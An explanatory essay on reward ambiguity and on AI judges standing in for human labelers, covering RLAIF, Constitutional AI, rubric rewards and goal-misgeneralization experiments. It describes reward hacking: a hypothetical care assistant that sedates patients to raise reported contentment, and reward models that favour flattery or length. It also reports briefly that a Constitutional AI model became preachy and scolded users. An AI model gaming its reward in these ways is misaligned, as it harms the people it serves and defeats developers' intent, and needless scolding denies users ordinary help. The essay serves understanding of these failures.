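# Using AI judges in place of people to resolve ambiguity in a learned reward

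## Reward ambiguity and the growing number of questions it raises

People who train AI systems can rarely fully specify what they want a system to do. Instead, they collect samples of its behavior, ask people which are better, and use the answers to fit a *reward function*, a rule that scores every outcome. Training then pushes the system toward high-scoring outcomes. For language models, the rule is usually a *reward model*, a second neural network that learns from people's preferences to score any output. This approach saves a lot of labor because people judge only a limited number of cases, and the reward function estimates how they would judge the rest.

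Several reward functions can fit every answer people have given so far but assign different rewards in later cases. This is called *reward ambiguity*, and each function that fits is a *candidate reward*. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because all the candidates fit it. Narrowing them down takes a *query*, a question whose answer would rule out some candidates, and there are soon more queries than people can answer. One proposal is to give the queries to an *AI judge*, a language model that picks the best of several outcomes or checks whether an outcome satisfies a rule.

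### The sedated patient

The researcher Stuart Armstrong often uses happiness to illustrate reward ambiguity, as in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In a hospital version of the example, the hospital trains an AI care assistant to keep patients happy, and nurses mark a few thousand patient-days as good or bad. On the good days, the patient told staff she was content, smiled a lot and was healthy. On the bad days, none of these was true. Three candidate rewards therefore fit the marks equally well: reported contentment, smiling and health.

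Then a heavily sedated man arrives on the ward, gravely ill and slack-faced. When a nurse asks how he feels, he mumbles that he is content. He gets the maximum score under the contentment reward and zero under the other two. Worse, an assistant that maximizes reported contentment can now easily get more of it by sedating more patients.

Asking the nurses whether this man is doing well narrows down the possible rewards. If they say yes, only reported contentment fits their answer. If they say no, smiling and health both fit, and telling them apart requires another case, such as a healthy patient with a paralyzed face.

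Some ambiguity is harmless, and the mathematics shows which. Feedback on language models mostly comes as comparisons, and the classical model for comparisons, Bradley–Terry, ties them to a reward $r$ like this:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted preference the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. This ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved, because the shifted reward ranks the outputs for each prompt in the same order. Problems arise when rewards agree on the pairs people compared but rank other pairs differently.

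*Position* (2026), a position paper on reward models for robots, tested three leading models on videos of real robots failing at their tasks. All three assigned increasing reward through the frames that showed the failure, because they had learned signs of progress that accompanied success in training. On simple pick-and-place tasks, such models order outcomes correctly 72 to 77% of the time, so a developer who tested only on those tasks might have missed the problem. The equivalent in language models is rewarding keywords, flattery or length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) partly attributes this to the same cause, which is that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives.

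### Splintering, and how to find the candidates

What happened on the ward is what Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call *model splintering*, in which conditions change so much that once-valid concepts no longer are. Their example is the definition of death as a stopped heart, which worked before the twentieth century because unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings.

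The proposed remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Candidate rewards differ in which part of the meaning they preserve, so this definition describes the task but gives no method for doing it.

A method for resolving this kind of ambiguity came from image recognition. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) starts from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals gets every training picture right, and so does one that recognizes backgrounds. Ordinary training produces one of the two, with no sign that the other exists. The method first generates the candidates (diversify) and then uses the answers to questions to pick one (disambiguate).

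To diversify, they give one network several output heads and train all of them together on this loss:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The $L_{\text{xent}}$ term makes each head $f_i$ fit the labeled training data. The $L_{\text{MI}}$ term penalizes mutual information between heads on new, unlabeled pictures, meaning how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could disagree with another on every picture by giving the opposite answer while relying on the same features. The $L_{\text{reg}}$ term is optional and stops a head from giving every new picture the same label. The two $\lambda$s set the weights.

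To disambiguate, they rank the new pictures by how far apart the heads' answers are, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, get true labels for the few at the top, and keep the head that does best on them. A cow in the desert would rank near the top. Sixteen labels were enough to choose between two heads, and in one experiment one label was enough. On bird photographs where the background had predicted the species perfectly in training, the chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst, compared with 36.0% for an ordinary ensemble with the same selection step.

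These results are good, but they come from a setting where the experimenters already had the right labels, such as "cow" for a picture of a cow. The hard part of the reward problem is that nobody has the right label for cases like the sedated man.

Using two heads also makes the list of candidates look more fixed than it is. Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any fragment of a curve would sort these images just as well, so hundreds of candidates fit. Which of them are worth telling apart depends on which pieces of the digits stop appearing together in later images.

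Armstrong suggests an alternative to asking, which is to combine the candidate rewards conservatively, for instance by adding up their logarithms. On the ward, with each reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the logarithm falls steeply as health nears zero, so mass sedation scores very badly without anyone having to ask about it. Such a mix could remove many queries. Armstrong concedes that it fails when candidates are direct opposites, and he calls it a placeholder more than a full method.

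### What would count as a right answer

Armstrong does not expect asking to identify a single best interpretation every time. He told AXRP that some old concepts have one real successor and others have several. For example, the physicist's temperature and the feeling of warmth both come from "it feels hot today". In the most extreme changes, he said, "it's really not clear what to do." The disambiguation stage may have no unambiguous choice to find. Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person therefore depends on what the person would have contributed, which varies with the query.

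Often the person already has an answer. For example, if the nurses were asked whether the assistant should sedate a healthy patient so that he will report contentment, they would immediately say no. On questions like this, an AI judge standing in for the nurses has to give their *immediate answer*, and anyone can check the judge by asking nurses a sample of the same questions.

In other cases the person has no firm answer yet but would reach one on reflection. A nurse may first think that the sedated man is comfortable and so doing well, then read his chart, talk to his family and decide that a lighter dose would serve him better. The judge's target is then the *considered answer*, and a quick label can be a poor guide to it. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, gives an idea of how far the two can differ. The task was to sort 174 uses of "they" on Reddit into plural, generic and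 singular. The standard was a linguist's own careful labels, which agreed closely with a colleague's when checked. The majority vote of the human annotators matched the standard on 86.2% of items, and the best language model, Kimi K3, matched it on 94.5%. The model was therefore right and the majority wrong on at least one item in twelve, and scoring against the majority vote would have counted those correct answers as errors. However, Hartmann had left out the perfectly ambiguous uses, so every item had an answer.

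Some questions stay unsettled however long people think about them. For example, informed and careful people disagree about how much awareness a dying patient should give up for pain relief. A judge can only represent opinion on such a question faithfully by reporting the spread of answers, such as 60% for and 40% against, because a single verdict either way would misrepresent it.

The boundaries between kinds of ambiguity are not sharp. Armstrong gives the worth of the Mona Lisa in human lives as an example of an undefined value. He adds that it is undefined for people who have not worked it out, and leaves open whether they would all reach the same figure.

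A single label does not show which sort of query produced it, and several labels show this only in part. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid online crowd workers to mark hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Pairs of workers agreed over 90% of the time on clear-cut topics and 56 to 69% of the time on contested ones. The researchers tested their classifiers against both majority labels and "soft" labels, which keep the spread of votes. Standard reward training tends to lose that spread. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to an even split gives both outputs the same reward, as it would if everyone had been indifferent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticizes pooled labels on related grounds, because a reward model cannot tell from them whether people were unanimous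 or evenly divided.

### Measuring agreement

Checking a judge against people requires a measure of agreement. *Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters who mostly say the same thing anyway, and *kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a nurse each approve 70% of cases and agree on 80%. If they answered independently, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. If each had approved 95% of cases, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and even 92% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16.

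Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

People don't reach a kappa of 1 with one another either, so researchers often compare a judge with the *human ceiling*, which is how much people agree with one another. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of software design advice, reports a kappa of 0.591 between its GPT-5.5 judge and the majority of human annotators. Pairs of experts averaged 0.724, so the study puts the judge at 82% of the ceiling. That figure is probably too generous, because a majority's labels are less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to agree with. In the TikTok study, for example, the expert had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority but averaged only 0.65 with individual workers. A fair ceiling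 would also compare individual people with the majority.

A simpler problem is that high agreement on a random sample can hide a judge's errors. Suppose the three rewards on the ward agree on 90% of patients, and the judge uses reported contentment, without anyone knowing, when the nurses mean health. The judge will still match the nurses on 90% of a random sample. All its errors will be in the other 10%, the *borderline cases*, which are the only ones where anyone needed its opinion.

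### Why the questions multiply

When the list of candidate rewards is fixed, each answer removes some of them, and the questions run out quickly. If every yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates in half and every answer is correct, ten questions reduce a thousand candidates to one. If each question can eliminate only one candidate, it takes 999. Real queries fall somewhere in between. Noisy answers also make it necessary to ask several people the same question, especially since the most informative questions are often the ones on which people disagree.

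However, the list changes as the ward admits new patients, such as a woman with dementia who has forgotten that she is in pain, then a child who smiles to please the doctors. Each can split a reward that had looked settled into several possible ones. Armstrong told AXRP that splintering is "constantly happening" and that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing", but that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. This is a reason for hope, but someone still has to recognize which extrapolations are acceptable, and much of the querying consists of asking people to do so.

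The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of outputs. Sixteen drafts of one reply make 120 pairs to compare. As a system learns to score well during training, it starts producing outputs unlike those people rated, so the old labels are of little use for judging the new ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* estimates that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of human preference judgments, for systems whose users and contexts number in the billions.

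### What an answer costs

The price of a human answer depends mostly on who gives it. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on labels for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents a comment. Experts cost far more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal work and valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they were recruited. The median comparison of two documents took 1.92 minutes, which comes to $4 or $32 at those rates.

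AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The small GPT-6 Luna costs 10 and 50 cents, according to the price card in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. If a query takes 2,000 tokens to read and 300 to answer, Astra costs 1.6 cents for reading and 1.2 cents for writing, or 2.8 cents in total.

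| Who answers | One answer | A million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, short comment | $0.083 | $83,000 |
| Lawyer, comparison of two documents | $4 to $32 | $4 million to $32 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.028 | $28,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.007 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00035 | $350 |

The rows give prices for different jobs. The crowd figure understates what people would charge for the query in the lower rows, because nobody reads 2,000 tokens of text for 8 cents. The AI figures can also be too low. A judge that reasons at length before it answers may write 3,000 tokens instead of 300, which raises Astra's price to 13.6 cents, more than the crowd label. For work that can wait, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists half the usual rate for GPT-6 Astra when customers submit queries in batches.

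Developers may run short of time before they run short of money. At the lawyers' median pace, a million comparisons would take 32,000 hours, a full working year for sixteen lawyers, and the system being trained would have changed long before they finished. Developers have therefore begun to use models to label comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, language models labeled preference pairs under much the same guidelines as the human annotators, with up to eight already labeled pairs as examples.

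## How an AI judge's answers become a reward

An AI judge answers one question at a time, but training needs a score for every output the system might produce. A developer therefore prompts the judge with an instruction and two outcomes, and records which outcome it prefers. After collecting many such preferences, the developer fits a reward model to them and trains the system, called the *policy*, on the reward model's scores. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The procedure is the same as for human feedback, except that a model supplies the preferences.

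### Asking the judge

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a typical prompt. It starts by explaining the task, either with a single question or with something close to the instructions that human annotators get. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text to respond to and the two candidate responses, and ends with a line that the judge completes with "1" or "2".

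A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to 1. On the hospital ward, outcome 1 might be a sedated patient who mumbles that he is content, and outcome 2 the same patient awake, in mild pain and talking to his daughter. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.24 and "2" a probability of 0.56, the label is 0.3 for outcome 1 and 0.7 for outcome 2. This is called a *soft label*, and it preserves the judge's uncertainty. Recording only the answer "2" would lose that information.

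Many judges favor whichever outcome is in a particular position in the prompt, a tendency known as *position bias*. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller models. The usual correction is to ask the judge twice, with the outcomes swapped the second time, and average the results. If the judge gives the waking patient 0.7 when he is listed second and 0.5 when he is listed first, the label is 0.6.

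Averaging the answers from both orders cancels the advantage of one position. However, a judge that confidently picks whichever outcome is shown second then produces the same label, 0.5, as a judge that finds the outcomes equally good. Anyone looking for borderline cases should therefore keep both answers, because a preference that changes with the order is a warning that the judge has no stable view.

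### Fitting a reward model to the answers

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Let $\mu$ be the judge's label for $y_1$, averaged over both orders. The developer then looks for the reward $r$ that minimizes this loss over all labeled pairs:

$$L(r) = -\sum \Big[ \mu \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) + (1-\mu) \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big) \Big]$$

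For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $\mu$, which happens when the two rewards differ by $\log(\mu / (1-\mu))$. This difference is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. An overconfident judge therefore pushes the rewards too far apart, in addition to getting some labels wrong.

This loss is the same whether the labels come from people or an AI judge. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as substituting an AI proxy for the human comparison probability, so the result depends on how well the proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects later training. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but systematic ones don't. If the judge on the ward favors reported contentment where the nurses mean health, more labels will give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

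Even perfect labels can produce the wrong reward, because the reward model has to extrapolate from the judge's answers, as it would from the nurses' marks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot arm that should pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. Every label was correct, and an ordinary reward model predicted 98% of new preferences of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the colors, its accuracy fell to 54%. A version that worked from images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, far below chance, so it had evidently learned to reward picking up the red cube. This happened even though the task description given to the reward model included the words "the larger cube".

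Even an AI judge that had the information that size mattered would have produced the same labels and led to the same failure. That information helps only if it reaches the reward model, either through pairs on which the candidate rewards disagree (such as a large blue cube against a small red one) or through feedback that carries more information than a preference.

The robot study tried the second route by attaching a reason to each preference, "the cube is larger". The method turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and each run of the robot into a vector $\phi$, then splits off the part of the run that points in the direction of the reason:

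$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi$$

Training then makes this part account for the preference and pushes the remainder to be about equal for the two runs. With a second task included in training, accuracy after the color swap rose to 82%, or 70.7% when working from images. Accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. However, the researchers generated the reasons automatically from the known right answer. A judge that had seen only large red cubes and small blue ones would have had to guess whether to write "larger" or "redder".

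### Training the policy

In the last step, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. As the outputs drift from the ones the judge labeled, the reward model becomes stale, and refitting it on new labels takes time.

Lee and colleagues tried leaving the reward model out. In their *direct RLAIF*, the judge rates each new output from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

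$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 thus gives a score of 7.5. The researchers rescaled these scores to lie between −1 and 1. On a summarization task, human evaluators preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with the same small model as judge in both cases. Direct scoring removes one round of extrapolation, so the cube problem can't arise in quite the same way. But it requires a call to the judge for every output the policy produces, and it trains the policy directly toward whatever the judge overrates.

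### Two early experiments

AI feedback became well known through Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful and that readily helped with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model answered each harmful request, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time in light of a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, which gave the second stage a reasonable starting point.

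In the second stage, RLAIF, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a judge chose between them using another randomly drawn principle. One such principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. This produced 182,831 comparisons. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

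Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it usually settled on one option in its reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers got their best results by clamping the probabilities to between 40 and 60%. Under the loss above, the reward difference that best fits any one label is then at most 0.41. Without the clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

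Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback. With too much training, though, it became preachy, scolding users or telling them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any hostile prompt. This looks like reward ambiguity again, since a measured refusal and a gushing one can both satisfy a principle of choosing the less harmful response, and the judge's labels didn't separate them well enough. It took people to notice the problem and rewrite some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

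Bai and colleagues did not compare AI and human labels for the same task in isolation. Lee and colleagues, at Google, did so a year later. Their judge was PaLM 2, a large model of the time, and their baseline was a policy without any reinforcement learning. Human evaluators then assessed the results:

| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
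| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

On the first two tasks, evaluators who compared the policies directly had no significant preference between the one trained on AI feedback and the one trained on human feedback. The researchers estimated that labeling with the model cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. Mixing the two kinds of feedback did not improve on human feedback alone.

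The experiment is good evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback for ordinary quality judgments, but weaker evidence for ambiguous ones. The judge agreed with people on 78% of the summary comparisons, which Lee and colleagues compared with an agreement rate of 73 to 77% among people. But they had kept only the comparisons on which the human annotator was highly confident, which removed many of the borderline cases, while the human figure was an estimate for the whole dataset. On the other two tasks, which had no such filter, the judge's agreement with people under the best prompts was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

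AI labels with this much disagreement could still train policies as good as those trained on human labels because the reward model smooths over scattered errors, and because the evaluators judged the policies on typical prompts, where most candidate rewards agree.

### Checklists, and what laboratories disclose

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later spread to rewards based on *rubrics*, which are checklists of what a good response should contain. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the standard formula, for a prompt $q$, a rubric $R$, a response $y$, criteria $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, and verdicts $v_i$ of 0 or 1:

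$$s_J(q,R,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, v_i(q,c_i,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for the ward might give 3 points for freedom from pain, 2 for being able to talk to family and 1 for reported contentment. The sedated man would meet the criteria for pain and contentment and score 4/6, or 0.67. If talking to family were worth 6 points instead, he would score 4/10, or 0.4, even though the judge's verdicts were the same. Much of the choice between candidate rewards is therefore made by setting the weights. If a person wrote them, people can at least see that choice and argue about it.

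Rubrics have made judges practical as rewards in fields where no program can check the answer. In medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports much better results from rubrics than from asking a judge for one overall rating on a scale. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The judging cost about $12, and the average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two.

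AI companies disclose less about their own training, but some confirm that they use AI judges in it. In November 2025 xAI announced that it had used frontier reasoning models as reward models for Grok 4.1 to improve its style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, all qualities on which reasonable people differ. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, still describes reward models trained on millions of human judgments as the main way to match models to what users want. It adds that such reward models pick up accidents of labeling and unintended biases, such as favoring flattery, and proposes distilling the reward models into readable rubrics.

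OpenAI and Anthropic each train their models toward a written document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec a target for training and names no single method for teaching it, because different behaviors need different techniques. It also acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations. So a detailed written target doesn't remove the problem of the red cube. None of these statements gives the share of training labels that come from AI judges or describes what happens when a judge's instructions don't settle a case.

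### The mouse and the cheese

The experiment that comes closest to using a judge to resolve reward ambiguity is small and fairly old. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a simple video game in which a mouse runs through a maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so "get the cheese" and "go to the upper right" fit the points equally well. Earlier research had shown that agents learn the second goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse runs competently to an empty corner.

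Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. It differs slightly from the case on the ward because the game's reward was correct all along, and the agent would have received it for reaching the cheese anywhere. In the training mazes, the agent never had to distinguish the cheese from its location to earn the reward.

Nait El Barj and Sautory trained an agent for 50 million steps and then paused. They showed GPT-4 Turbo samples from 300 of the agent's runs and asked how it might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the answer mentioned that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The answers also included other possible problems, and one listed eight, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses, with the location of the cheese second. The researchers acted on the problem with the cheese's location, which they already knew was the real fault.

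They next placed the cheese at random throughout the maze and recorded 158 runs by the half-trained agent. Pairing runs from mazes of equal size gave 1,800 comparisons for GPT-4 to label. The model chose the run in second place 56% of the time and the run in first place 43% of the time, so the researchers asked for every comparison in both orders and averaged. They fitted a reward model $\mathcal{R}$ that scores each step of a run and adds up the scores:

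$$\hat{P}(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\omega^1} \mathcal{R}(s_t, s_{t+1}) - \sum_{\omega^2} \mathcal{R}(s_t, s_{t+1})\Big)$$

Here $\omega^1$ and $\omega^2$ are the two runs, and $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$. On new pairs, the reward model's clear preferences matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but it predicted only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

Finally, the agent trained for another 25 million steps in the *original* mazes, with this reward in place of the game's. The researchers repeated the experiment with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes, from 1 (always in the corner) to 10, and compared each agent with one trained only on the game's reward. In mazes with the cheese at random locations, the judge's reward led to better results at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at sizes 1, 8 and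 10.

Most of this pattern makes sense. With a large region, the ordinary agent often sees the cheese away from the corner and learns to look for it without help. At size 1, a mouse that seeks the cheese and one that heads for the corner take the same path in every training maze, so even a perfect judge can't favor one over the other by scoring those paths. At sizes in between, the two goals lead to different paths in some training mazes, and the judge's reward gives those mazes more weight. The gain at size 9 but not at 8 suggests that some of the smaller differences are noise.

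*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical account of the same effect. When situations that separate the two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little average reward, so ordinary training hardly corrects it. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's worst shortfall instead of maximizing its average score, which makes the rare situations count. This requires a correct reward for those situations, but no judge. Nait El Barj and Sautory could also have kept training in the varied mazes with the game's own points, but they ruled this out to imitate cases where there is no reward outside the original setting.

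The researchers also tested whether the judge could solve mazes itself. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, but it solved only 5 of 50 mazes, and those 5 needed at most three moves each. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it can't perform. However, half of the runs reached the cheese, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.54. Current models would do far better than GPT-4 Turbo at both tasks, but the judge's accuracy is not the main limit on what the experiment can show.

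### The prompt had already given the answer

The main limitation is that GPT-4's labeling prompt specified the goal. It stated twice that the mouse should get to the cheese, and it marked the cheese's square on the map as "the goal". This left GPT-4 no ambiguity to resolve. It only had to check whether a list of coordinates ended on that square, which a few lines of code could have done without error.

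On the ward, the nurses would likewise tell the judge that they mean health, then have it read the charts. This can save a lot of work when checking is laborious and no program can do it. But the nurses have already settled the question that made the sedated man a hard case, and the judge only applies their answer to more patients.

GPT-4 did contribute an idea in the earlier step, when it named location as a rival to cheese. This helped with diversifying by adding a candidate to the list. Showing that a judge can also choose among the candidates is harder and needs a different experiment.

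Such an experiment could keep the mazes and change the prompt. The prompt would call the cheese "an object" and leave out the words "goal", "mouse" and "cheese", since they could tell the judge that the cheese is the goal. The judge would see some successful training runs, all ending at an object in the upper right corner. It would then compare two new runs, one ending at the object and the other in that corner, which is now empty.

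A judge that picks the object every time may just have a sensible default, because objects are goals more often than corners are. To test whether the judge can tell what the developer wants, the experimenter should give half of the trials a developer who wants the corner, perhaps because the exit is there and the object happened to lie beside it. The training runs look identical in both halves, so a judge that must choose will be right half of the time on average. The experimenter can then add clues one by one, such as a remark that the building is on fire, and measure how much each improves the judge's answers.

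Two additions would make the results more useful. The judge should be allowed to answer that both goals fit, which is the correct answer when there are no clues, and people should be given the same prompts as the judge. If nearly everyone assumes that the object is the goal, then a judge that assumes so too is a fair stand-in for people's immediate answer, even though the training runs don't determine which goal is right. The worrying cases are those where the judge's default assumption differs from people's.

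An older study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), did something like the first half of this for text. It gave GPT-3 models labeled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested which feature the models followed on new text. The models had clear defaults. For example, they strongly favored sentiment over punctuation. A written instruction or more meaningful label words could shift them toward the other feature, but strong defaults were hard to overcome. Most people would probably also guess sentiment, so this default does little harm. The finding matters more when a developer wants the less obvious reading.

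### Experiments that leave more to the model

Like the maze experiment, most research on using language and vision-language models to give rewards states the goal explicitly. *GoalLadder* (2025), for example, starts from instructions such as "open the drawer". Even when the goal is stated, vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot run if someone paraphrases the instruction, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026).

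In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot arm carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration showed the preferred route, and an incomplete command explained it. "Stay away" omitted what to avoid, and "Table" left open whether to stay close to the table or away from it. GPT-5 received the command, the demonstrated route and the shortest possible route, and had to infer the full command by comparing the two routes. For example, if the demonstrated route swings wide around the laptop, "stay away" probably means away from the laptop.

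The model's answers included the intended command 76.4% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded about 42% of the time, because one kind of command had three possible objects and the other had two possible relations. So the model resolved an ambiguity that no one had resolved for it, at least when the demonstration contained the answer and the prompt listed the objects to consider.

GPT-5 was much worse at recognizing when more than one reading was possible. It was told to return every reading that fit, but it returned 1.12 on average, so at most 12% of its answers contained more than one. About 24% of its answers missed the intended reading. In at least about half of its errors, therefore, it gave a single wrong reading. Someone using such a model to decide which queries to send to a person would have had no warning in those cases.

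In the next step of the method, a second model, GPT-4o, used the command to mark which parts of the scene mattered, so that the reward could leave out the rest. With GPT-5's completed commands, the share of marked parts that mattered rose from 53% to 71%. But the share of important parts that GPT-4o marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%, because a confident misreading of the command makes the reward leave out what the person cared about.

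Rewards learned with this masking from the completed commands picked the better of two routes 21.4% more often than a standard method trained on the ambiguous commands. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on its most accurate round, which nobody could identify without already knowing the right answers.

Models also seem to ask few clarifying questions. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether four families of open-weight models could infer a person's true goals from the person's plan when the person and the robot understood the world differently. As the researchers had expected, none of the models asked a question, though the prompts did request an answer in a single step. Success varied widely, with Qwen identifying 88% of the goals in its best domain and Gemma only 47% in its worst.

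Models are more likely to fill in an omission correctly when it is a common one. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) removed requirements from developers' prompts and counted how often models met them anyway. Models met 70.7% of the requirements about format but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in some situations. This is a bad sign for using AI judges on borderline cases, where the right answer often depends on an unwritten condition, such as "unless the patient is too drowsy to know". The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably guess more of the conditions, but a guess based on what most developers want will still be wrong for a developer who wants something else.

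Some designs limit the damage from a wrong guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model's preferences only as hints on top of a correct but sparse reward, which pays out when the robot has finished its task. From the preferences, the method learns a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising each state looks. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a bonus of

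$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Along any path, the bonuses largely cancel, and what remains depends on where the path starts and ends and not on the route. The best policy therefore stays the same whatever $\Phi$ is, and a bad judge can only slow learning down.

The researchers tested this on a door-opening task by replacing the model with a simulated judge of fixed accuracy. Hints sped up learning when the judge was right at least 60% of the time. The robot still learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. But this protection depends on an underlying correct reward that defines success. The hospital has no such reward for the sedated man, so a judge's mistake about him would become part of the goal.

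## How often judges match people on borderline cases

If a judge's reading of the sedated man can become part of the goal, it matters how often that reading matches the nurses'. Studies have compared judges with people on many tasks, and the results range from as good as another expert to little better than chance. Much of the difference comes from which cases the researchers chose.

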